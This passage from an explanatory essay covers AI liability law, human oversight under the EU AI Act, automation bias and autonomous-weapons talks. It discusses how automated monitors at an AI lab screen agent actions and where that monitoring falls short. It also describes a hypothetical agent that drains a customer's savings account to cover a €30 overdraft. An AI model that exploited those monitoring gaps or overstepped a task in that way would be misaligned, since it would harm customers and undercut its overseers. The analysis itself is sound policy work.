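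Still, courts usually require only that the *kind* of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case, workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp in, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. The mower's maker could likewise foresee that a machine with blades might injure someone it failed to recognise.

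Courts have also found some cases about language model errors easy to decide. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot had made the mistake, because the general risk was obvious and the correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website.

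Cases are harder when the victim must show what the defendant should have done differently. Reed and colleagues note that judges normally imagine themselves in the defendant's position, which they can't do with an AI system. They suggest asking whether the system performed at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. This would give courts a familiar standard, but a system that makes fewer mistakes than people overall may still make some that no person would, such as failing to see Ines, whom a human gardener would have seen.

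Negligence law can also discourage companies from learning about their own systems. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence that a company knew about a problem, while a company that monitors little can plead ignorance. Courts can counter this by asking what the company should have known and by treating the lack of monitoring as negligent in itself.

### One injury under the new product rules

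The EU has made such claims easier with a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under both the old and the new rules, a victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, and courts must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The maker of Matthias's lift would therefore find it harder to argue that the lift learned the dangerous behaviour on its own.

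Proof has been the main obstacle. Suppose an expert analysis of the mower's neural network would cost €60,000. Ines's injury is worth €40,000, so it would make no sense for her to pay for the analysis.

| What Ines needs | Under the 1985 directive | Under the new directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence from the maker | It depends on national court rules | If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence |
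| Proof of a defect | She has to prove it, though courts may draw inferences | The court presumes a defect if the maker withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if the mower obviously malfunctioned in normal use |
| Proof that the defect caused the injury | She has to prove it, though courts may draw inferences | The court presumes this if such a defect typically causes such injuries |
| A technical account of the failure | Her expert may have to provide one | If proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is *likely* |

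Ines might show that other mowers of the same model had hit people lying under blankets, and that competing models stop when they touch something. If the court then presumes a defect, the maker can try to rebut this, for example with evidence that someone had disabled the mower's safety features. But the maker must now pay for the €60,000 analysis or lose the case. A maker that already understands its product can defend itself more cheaply, so the directive gives companies a financial reason to build systems they can explain, though it doesn't require them to.

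The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an accessible way, so the maker can't just send Ines millions of numbers from the network.

In most EU countries, the maker can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Makers of neural networks may try to use this defence whenever a failure surprises them. But the test is strict, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the maker knew. A trial with a few dozen common garden objects would probably have revealed the problem with blankets.

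The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data not used solely for work. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so someone wrongly refused a loan can't claim under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped with some of those claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

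Ines may not know whether the fault lay in the mower or in a vision model that its maker bought from another company. Under the directive, she can claim the full amount from the mower's maker, or from the supplier if a defect in the vision model made the mower defective. The companies can then argue over who should bear the cost.

Responsibility is harder to allocate when an AI agent provides a service. Suppose a developer trains a model to persist until it finishes a task. A software firm connects the model to a payment system, and a bank tells the resulting agent to help customers avoid overdrafts. The agent empties a customer's fixed-term savings account to cover a €30 overdraft, and she loses €400 in interest. Each company's choice may have been reasonable on its own. Reed and colleagues cite the argument that coherent accountability requires one party to have knowledge and control at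 the same time. In this example, none of the three companies had both.

They would keep the bank primarily responsible but also hold suppliers accountable according to their contribution to the risk, their knowledge and control, and their ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which supplies AI to businesses, funded the research, but this proposal would increase suppliers' duties. The customer could end up pursuing three companies for a third of her money each, though. Letting her recover everything from the bank, which could then claim from the others, would avoid this.

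Regulators have generally refused to accept a system's autonomy as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, then argued that no human had decided to discriminate. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do to consumers, just as they are for what their employees do, even if another company supplied the agent. So the retailer could not blame its developer for the refused refunds.

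The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has not settled the question. Its rules make named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a firm's business. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in 2026, warned that the regulator might be unable to identify who is responsible for an AI agent's decision, or that the responsible people might be unable to exercise "meaningful human control". It called for regulators and consumers to be able to understand what an agent did, on whose authority and with what result. Traceability of this kind is a more realistic demand than a full explanation of the model's reasoning. Reed and colleagues report that the review left it to future reform of liability rules to decide whether an agent's autonomy can be a defence.

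The FCA belongs to a joint forum with the Competition and Markets Authority, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom. Coordination matters because a firm may have to answer to several of them for one agent. For instance, if monitoring required by the FCA reveals bias, the same evidence may show a breach of data protection law. Reed and colleagues found that guidance on autonomous AI from the FCA, Ofcom and the data protection regulator was still at the research or consultation stage, so firms had to design safeguards without knowing what these regulators would consider adequate.

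British regulators can also reach suppliers through their customers. Financial firms that outsource services must ensure that the provider discloses developments that could materially affect its work and gives the regulator access to relevant data. AI companies are likely to resist making promises in contracts about agents whose behaviour they can't predict. Since 2025 the Treasury has also been able to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and those suppliers must then undergo tests and annual reviews. But that power is meant to protect financial stability and would not get the customer's €400 back.

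### Paying without an explanation

*Strict liability* goes further than product liability, because the victim doesn't need to prove carelessness or a defect. Whoever runs the activity pays for the harm it causes. Many countries already apply this rule to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. If lawmakers extended it to autonomous systems, a company could operate a system that nobody understands, provided it paid for any harm the system caused.

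Besides compensating victims, strict liability can give companies better incentives than negligence does, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980). Suppose each trip by a delivery robot earns its owner €0.50 before accident costs but causes pedestrians an average of €0.80 of harm, even with every precaution a court would demand. Under negligence law the careful owner pays nothing, so it keeps running the robot and pedestrians bear the harm. Under strict liability the owner loses €0.30 per trip, so it has to make the robot safer, use it less or withdraw it. The court doesn't need to know which precaution would work, which is a great advantage when the company understands the system better than anyone else.

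Strict liability also makes unpredictability expensive for owners. Suppose an insurer knows only that a robot's annual chance of causing a €40,000 injury is between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The fair premium could be anything from €4 to €400, and a cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range. An owner who can show, through long testing or an understanding of how the robot works, that the risk is near the bottom saves most of that money.

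Britain already has something similar for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. This strict liability reduces the need for comprehensibility because the victim does not have to explain the software's mistake, but someone still needs records to establish that the car was driving itself and caused the accident.

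The incentives weaken when a company can't pay for the harm it could cause. A start-up with €5 million in assets and no insurance has at most €5 million to lose, even if its system could cause €100 million of harm. Compulsory insurance helps, but insurers may refuse to cover rare disasters whose risk they can't estimate. Companies may also escape paying for many small losses that nobody bothers to claim, such as several hundred refused refunds, unless a regulator pursues them together or customers bring a class action.

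Strict liability also does little for people who want a decision changed. A Houston teacher would probably rather keep her job than receive damages for losing it, and to keep it she would need to show that her score was wrong. Some harms can't be repaired. The Australian government agreed to pay Robodebt's victims A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and a further A$475 million in 2025. In between, the royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the scheme pursued them for debts. Preventing such harm requires someone who can recognise that a system is going wrong and has the power to stop it in time.

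## Does a human overseer keep control?

Many laws assign that job to a human overseer. For the EU's high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act describes what the overseer should be able to do. Take a recruiter who supervises software that ranks job applicants. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the software in a form that enables the recruiter to:

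- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the software at all
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the Act's other requirements already cover matters such as risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer is there particularly for risks that remain after the developer has met those requirements. Many of these will be failures the developer did not foresee, so it can't tell the recruiter what to look for.

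Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A stop button and a warning about automation bias might satisfy a lenient regulator even if nobody presses the button when they should.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a task because a machine does it better than people, then ask a person to check the machine. The person can't redo the machine's work in real time, so they can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a screen on which little happens. Their skills also fade from lack of practice, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

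Trust in an automated system makes human oversight worse. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999) by having students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded to 97 percent of the events they were supposed to notice. Students with an aid that was usually right responded to only 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, although they had the same gauges.

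Psychologists call this an *omission error*. In a *commission error*, the person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed in "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023) that experts make these errors too. They gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Experience helped a great deal, but wrong advice still misled the most experienced radiologists on many scans they would probably have read correctly alone.

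People watch a machine more carefully when it often fails, so vigilance tends to fall as reliability rises. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5 percent of good applicants and a wary recruiter catches 80 percent of these mistakes, so 1 percent of good applicants are turned away. A better tool wrongly rejects only 0.1 percent, but the recruiter trusts it and catches only 10 percent of its mistakes, so 0.09 percent are turned away. The better tool is still much fairer to applicants, but an employer who expected the recruiter to keep catching 80 percent of mistakes would have predicted 0.02 percent, less than a quarter of the true figure.

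Complacency is a good reason not to count the overseer as a strong second barrier, though it hardly justifies preferring bad software. The dangerous systems are those that people trust but that still need supervision. Complacency stops mattering only when a machine is so reliable that nobody needs to watch it, as with a car's automatic gearbox.

For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. A second checker may help less than expected, because people often make less effort when they share a task. If each checker independently misses 20 percent of false matches, both will miss 4 percent. If sharing the task raises each checker's miss rate to 40 percent, both will miss 16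 percent.

### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI systems, and people using AI systems on the same task. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

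People working with AI did better than people working alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns, with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

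| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who can't recognise a fake review will struggle to tell when the AI has misjudged one. If so, oversight works best on tasks people can already do well without the AI, but governments often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff.

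The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, as most overseers do, and gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing, though the gain rests on too few results to rule out chance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 mostly newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

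Neither analysis shows that removing the overseer is safe. The experiments mostly measured average performance on short tasks, and an overseer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster. A society might also have reasons other than accuracy for wanting a person to decide someone's benefits or prison sentence. But an employer that has a recruiter oversee a hiring tool can't assume that hiring decisions will improve.

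### Explanations and wrong advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that explanations often make overseers worse at recognising bad advice. In one set of experiments, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan found that highlighting words in a hotel review increased people's trust in an AI's verdict on whether the review was fake, even when the words were chosen at random. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments described earlier, a visible model made people worse at noticing its mistakes.

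Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference on average. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. But both findings could hold even if explanations made oversight worse.

Suppose an AI advises a reviewer on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right about 90. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 80 percent of the right advice and half of the wrong advice, and so makes 72 + 5 = 77 correct decisions. Explanations make the advice more persuasive, so the reviewer now accepts 90 percent of the right advice and 80 percent of the wrong advice, and makes 81 + 2 = 83 correct decisions. But the reviewer now catches two of the AI's ten mistakes instead of five, so the explanations improve decisions on average while making the reviewer a weaker safeguard. With or without explanations, the reviewer makes fewer correct decisions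 than the 90 the AI would have made alone.

An explanation is more useful to an overseer who can check it against other information. If a system says it rejected an applicant because of a two-year gap in employment, a recruiter with the applicant's CV can see that there was no gap. When the recruiter has only the score, the explanation may do no more than reassure them.

### Overriding and stopping

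Green surveyed 41 policies and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack, and that they give agencies an excuse to adopt flawed software.

Human overseers are often allowed to override an algorithm, but that doesn't guarantee they will do it well. American judges often reject a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and they have sometimes treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. London police trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling, which allowed judges to consult a risk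 score but not to let it determine the sentence. Consulting a score is pointless unless it sometimes changes the sentence, and in that case the score needs to be good enough for that purpose.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use software that scores calls about possible abuse or neglect, and for a time a fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they didn't know about the fault. They had other evidence, including what the caller had said. This suggests that Green goes slightly too far in treating human review as a failure in general. An overseer with independent information and expertise can catch errors that one who sees only the output will miss.

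Stopping a machine requires less expertise, but the overseer has to do it before the harm is irreversible. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers in a simulator took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. At 70 miles per hour, the slowest driver would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over. The car also needs a safe way to stop, since halting in the fast lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than continuing.

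Staff at the American trading firm Knight Capital could intervene when its software failed, but they didn't understand the fault. On 1 August 2012, the software began sending millions of unintended orders because a technician had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, which still contained an obsolete function. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff needed to understand the fault to repair the system, but they could have stopped the orders without a diagnosis by disconnecting it from the market.

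### The driver in the Uber car

Overseers who fail to intervene may take the blame for a system that others designed. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who could have braked at any time. Investigators found that she spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, mostly towards a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash.

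But Uber had made the crash more likely. It had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which left Vasquez alone with a kind of monitoring that people do badly. It had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and that software waited a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber recorded its drivers on video but rarely checked whether they were watching the road. The Safety Board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

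Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this pattern, using cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and named it the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the accident, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

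Vasquez doesn't fit the idea perfectly, because she could have prevented the death by doing her job. But she didn't control the number of operators, the braking delay or the supervision of drivers, and the people who did faced no charges. Punishing only the driver also gives the company little reason to change these conditions.

A clearer example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. Green recounts that all three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and that the police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but their superiors had chosen to give them this tool.

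Naming an overseer can weaken accountability if a court or regulator questions only that person. The court or regulator should also ask who decided what the overseer would see, how many cases they had to handle, and what would happen to them if they stopped the system.

### One minute per action

AI agents make it much harder for people to check each action. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which takes 20 actions an hour that someone ought to review, and each review takes one minute. Every hour, the agents create 20,000 minutes of review work, enough to occupy about 333 reviewers without a break. If the agents run day and night and reviewers work 40 hours a week, the company has to employ about 1,400 reviewers.

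Some companies already run far more agents than this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures for its own research and engineering. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If each agent took 20 actions an hour and each action took a minute to review, they would need 10,000 reviewers at once. The company actually counted more than a billion agent decisions that month. Reviewing each for a minute would take over 22,000 people at any given moment, or about 94,000 employees working 40-hour weeks. The Decoder reports that checking code by hand has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

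Anthropic therefore uses software to do most of the checking. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and blocks about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in August. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and selects about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

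People can spend hours on each case when there are only 50 a week, but control now depends mainly on whether the monitors pick the right 50. The figures don't measure how much misconduct the monitors miss, so a low blocking rate could mean either well-behaved agents or a poor monitor. People could estimate how much is missed by reading a random sample of the transcripts that no monitor selected. As with the tests of the refund agent, they would need to read about 30,000 transcripts and find no serious misconduct to show that fewer than one in 10,000 contains any, and they would have to recognise it reliably. At half an hour each, that would occupy about 94 people for a month. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators follow such measurements, which would help because it currently reports on itself.

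### What makes oversight work better

The retailer with the refund agent could employ 104 clerks to spend a minute on each of its 50,000 daily claims. They would approve nearly everything, and most would soon stop reading. Alternatively, it could let the agent pay small refunds alone and send clerks only the cases in which a mistake would hurt a customer badly, such as refusals above €100. If there are 1,000 of these a day, 11 clerks could spend five minutes on each, which would give them time to read the customer's message and look at the photograph before deciding.

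In 2018, New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, designed its claims software so that it can accept a simple claim, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, but cannot decline any claim. The software passes anything complicated or doubtful to staff. A mistake by the software may cost ACC money, but it can't deprive an injured person of treatment without a human decision. ACC receives about two million claims a year and accepts around 96 percent of them. This division of work succeeds because the harmful decisions are rare and easy to identify. It would be harder to apply to an agent that edits software, where a small change can have serious effects.

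Escalation also needs a good rule for choosing cases. An agent's own confidence may be a poor guide, as the airline-service tests showed, so the retailer should escalate some random cases as well as those with low confidence scores. The random cases would also show whether the rule was missing a whole type of mistake.

People easily overlook rare errors, even when they are trying to find them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, as a baggage screener searches for weapons. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Because real weapons are rare, airports insert fake ones into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. The retailer could do the same by adding deliberately wrong refusals to the clerks' queue and removing them before they reached any customer.

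Planted errors also show how well the clerks spot errors. If the clerks catch 60 of 100 planted errors and 12 real ones in the same week, there were probably about 20 real errors, and the clerks missed about eight. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and clerks may learn to recognise the planted ones.

Asking overseers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's can reduce their dependence on it, though this saves less labour. Overseers also need their decisions to take effect. In Liu and Xu's example, a diagnostic system must accept and act on a correction from a doctor who disagrees with it. Employers can undermine this authority without removing it. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but overriding it requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, a busy clerk will accept more recommendations. A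 clerk who fears a reprimand for halting the agent unnecessarily will hesitate to halt it at all.

Green would make agencies prove that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm for important decisions. They would have to justify the algorithm in writing, publish evidence that staff could oversee it as planned, and obtain public approval. This would be slow, and a small agency might struggle to run the necessary experiments. But a trial with planted errors is fairly cheap, and it would give a regulator an estimate of how many mistakes the overseer will catch, which Article 14 does not expressly require. If the estimate is low, the agency would have to improve the software, limit what it can do, or decide not to use it.

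## How have states applied these conditions to autonomous weapons?

An army can't undo a missile strike the way a retailer can repay a customer whose claim its agent wrongly refused. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and many states want to add one on autonomous weapons.

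Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without intervention by a human operator. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who must activate such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

### A legal duty to look ahead

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, already requires attackers to make predictions. They must distinguish between civilians and combatants, and may not use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking that the target is military and choosing a time when few civilians are nearby.

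Under these rules, commanders are judged by what they could reasonably have known beforehand. If a commander has good evidence that an arms depot contains no civilians, but a family has secretly taken shelter there, the attack may be lawful even though the forecast was wrong. Singapore's delegate argued in the final week of the Geneva talks that the legal standard is forward-looking but does not require perfect prediction, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. But a commander with no basis for a forecast can't weigh harm against advantage.

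The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, told the same meeting that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. This standard is compatible with air defence, where missiles may arrive within seconds. For that reason, Singapore objected to wording that seemed to require constant human control while a system operates.

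### Predicting a machine, a mission and its effects

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) asks how predictable and understandable a military AI system must be in a given use. He distinguishes between the predictability of the technology, its operation, and its effects. A system may perform just as it did in tests, yet its operators may still be unable to predict what it will do on a particular mission or whom it will harm.

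Although an anti-personnel mine contains no AI, it shows that a weapon's technology can be predictable even when its operation and effects are not. The mine explodes when someone puts enough weight on it, but nobody knows when that will happen, or whether the victim will be a soldier the next day or a child 30 years later. Anyone can understand how a mine works, yet this doesn't help the person who laid it predict the victim.

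States responded by limiting how long some mines could stay active. Under a 1996 protocol to the Geneva convention, at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Most countries later banned anti-personnel mines altogether under a separate treaty.

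Understanding how a weapon works is more useful when it can make up for missing test results. For example, the tests of a drone that searches for mobile missile launchers might include no buses, so they couldn't provide an error rate for buses. But an engineer who knows that the drone relies on a vehicle's length and heat would suspect that it might attack a bus, and could tell the commander to keep it away from bus routes. Without that knowledge, nobody would have a particular reason to worry about buses.

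### Ten hours or one

A commander can also make a weapon's effects more predictable by tightening its operating limits. Suppose the drone searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours. When the patrol begins, surveillance shows no civilian vehicles resembling launchers, but long civilian lorries arrive at an average rate of 0.002 per square kilometre per hour. The drone finds every lorry and, according to tests, mistakes one in 20 for a launcher.

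The expected number of mistaken attacks is

area × time × 0.002 × 1/20

For the ten-hour patrol, this is 100 × 10 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.1. If the lorries arrive independently and the drone's errors are independent too, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. The commander can reduce it as follows:

| Patrol | Lorries expected | Chance of a mistaken attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
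| Ten hours over 100 km² | 2 | 9.5% |
| One hour over 100 km² | 0.2 | 1% |
| One hour over 10 km² | 0.02 | 0.1% |

The commander doesn't need to know how the drone distinguishes lorries from launchers. The limits also give some protection if the test results are wrong. Suppose dust in this region makes the drone mistake one lorry in four for a launcher. The chance of a mistaken attack rises to 39 percent on the long patrol, but only to 0.5 percent on the short patrol over the small area. Operating limits can partly replace comprehensibility because they reduce the damage an unexplained weakness can do.

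Limits on a patrol's duration and area don't replace prediction, because the commander still needs estimates of the traffic and the error rate. A hundred short patrols over small areas add up to the same exposure as one long patrol over the large area, with 0.1 mistaken attacks expected in either case. The short patrols are safer only if someone checks recent surveillance before each launch and cancels when lorries are nearby. Much of their benefit is that a person has to decide again each time, with information that is minutes rather than hours old.

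The calculation also assumes that lorries come one at a time. If 20 identical lorries arrived in a convoy and the drone mistook one for a launcher, it might mistake them all for the same reason. A limit of one attack per patrol would at least prevent it from destroying the rest. The limits must also hold in practice, and an enemy who interferes with satellite navigation might lead the drone out of its permitted area.

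Limits on the type of target can matter as much as limits on time and area. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and its operators had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found several causes, including that the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might have prevented the attack without making the software easier to understand.

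### Are tests enough?

Testing produced the figure of one mistake in 20, but it may not show why the drone was right the other 19 times. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), the retired British air force lawyer William Boothby asks whether good test results can justify using a weapon that may be right for the wrong reasons. A drone that recognised launchers by the desert behind them, as the classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, could do well in trials and then fail disastrously in a town.

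Boothby expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and to demand more of it when errors would do more harm. He doesn't conclude that unexplained systems are unlawful. He also accepts that people make mistakes, and probably make more as war speeds up. But investigators can usually work out why a person made a mistake and teach others to avoid it, whereas they may not be able to do so with an AI system, or not quickly enough.

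This affects commanders because they normally rely on their government to review a new weapon before issuing it. A reviewer considers only the circumstances in which the armed forces intend to use the weapon, so a change in those circumstances calls for new legal advice. Boothby thinks testers would have to reproduce the data and tasks the system will meet, and check that it reliably warns its operator of malfunctions. They would also need a complete list of what could make it fail, including hacking, bias and deception by the AI. Nobody has such a list for a large neural network, which is a good reason to keep operating limits tight even after successful tests.

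### The December 2025 draft

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva, led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to settle what a possible agreement on autonomous weapons would contain. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), made prediction a condition of using these weapons. It would have banned their use if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances.

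The draft also listed ways in which states should keep control:

- restrict the types of target, the duration, the area, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through learning during the mission
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
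- use it only against military objects, within a defined perimeter

The other restrictions depend on the one against changing the mission. If the drone could decide by itself to search for another two hours or attack a new kind of vehicle, the commander's calculation would no longer apply.

The draft didn't set a maximum area or duration. The ICRC's delegate defended a later version that also had no fixed thresholds, because the details vary from case to case. A ship's missile defences might operate safely for weeks in open sea, whereas an hour could be too long for a weapon over a city. The disadvantage is that each state would decide for itself whether its limits were tight enough.

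The draft would also have required states to use tests, realistic simulations and training to make sure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. Operators would have needed controls they could understand. The draft did not require anyone to understand how the weapon's software reached a decision, and it did not contain the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" or "explainability".

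### The dispute over four words

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that understanding a weapon's effects depends on all four and asked the group to restore them. By the summer of 2026, a new draft had done so. Paragraph 39(c) required all four in the operation and functioning of autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC considered the paragraph essential because it helped turn the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practical requirements.

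Pakistan gave the clearest defence of the four words during the final week, in another United Nations transcript. Commanders need predictability to anticipate what a weapon will do and judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful. They also need reliability, because that judgement means little unless the weapon consistently behaves as expected. Investigators need traceability and explainability to establish afterwards what happened and who was responsible. Predictability and reliability are therefore conditions for control, while traceability and explainability are mainly conditions for accountability.

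Russia objected that it did not know exactly what these concepts meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates agreed that there were no settled definitions. Their concern was reasonable, as the United Kingdom's explanation of "traceable" in another United Nations transcript shows. The United Kingdom said that in this field the term generally means that someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not that someone can trace a weapon's action to the person accountable for it. It therefore preferred to mention only explainability.

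The chair had deleted "adequately" from the requirement that systems be adequately predictable and reliable, because some delegations found the word ambiguous. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system. Australia and Singapore also wanted the word restored. Their request was reasonable, since even a perfect test record can't rule out occasional failures, but "adequately" would not specify how many failures were acceptable.

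The United States objected that no rule of humanitarian law requires anyone to understand a weapon in the abstract. It offered to accept testing that allowed people to understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects, and to use it in compliance with the rules on attacks. Its delegate also opposed the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, saying that the ban was unclear and that existing prohibitions covered it.

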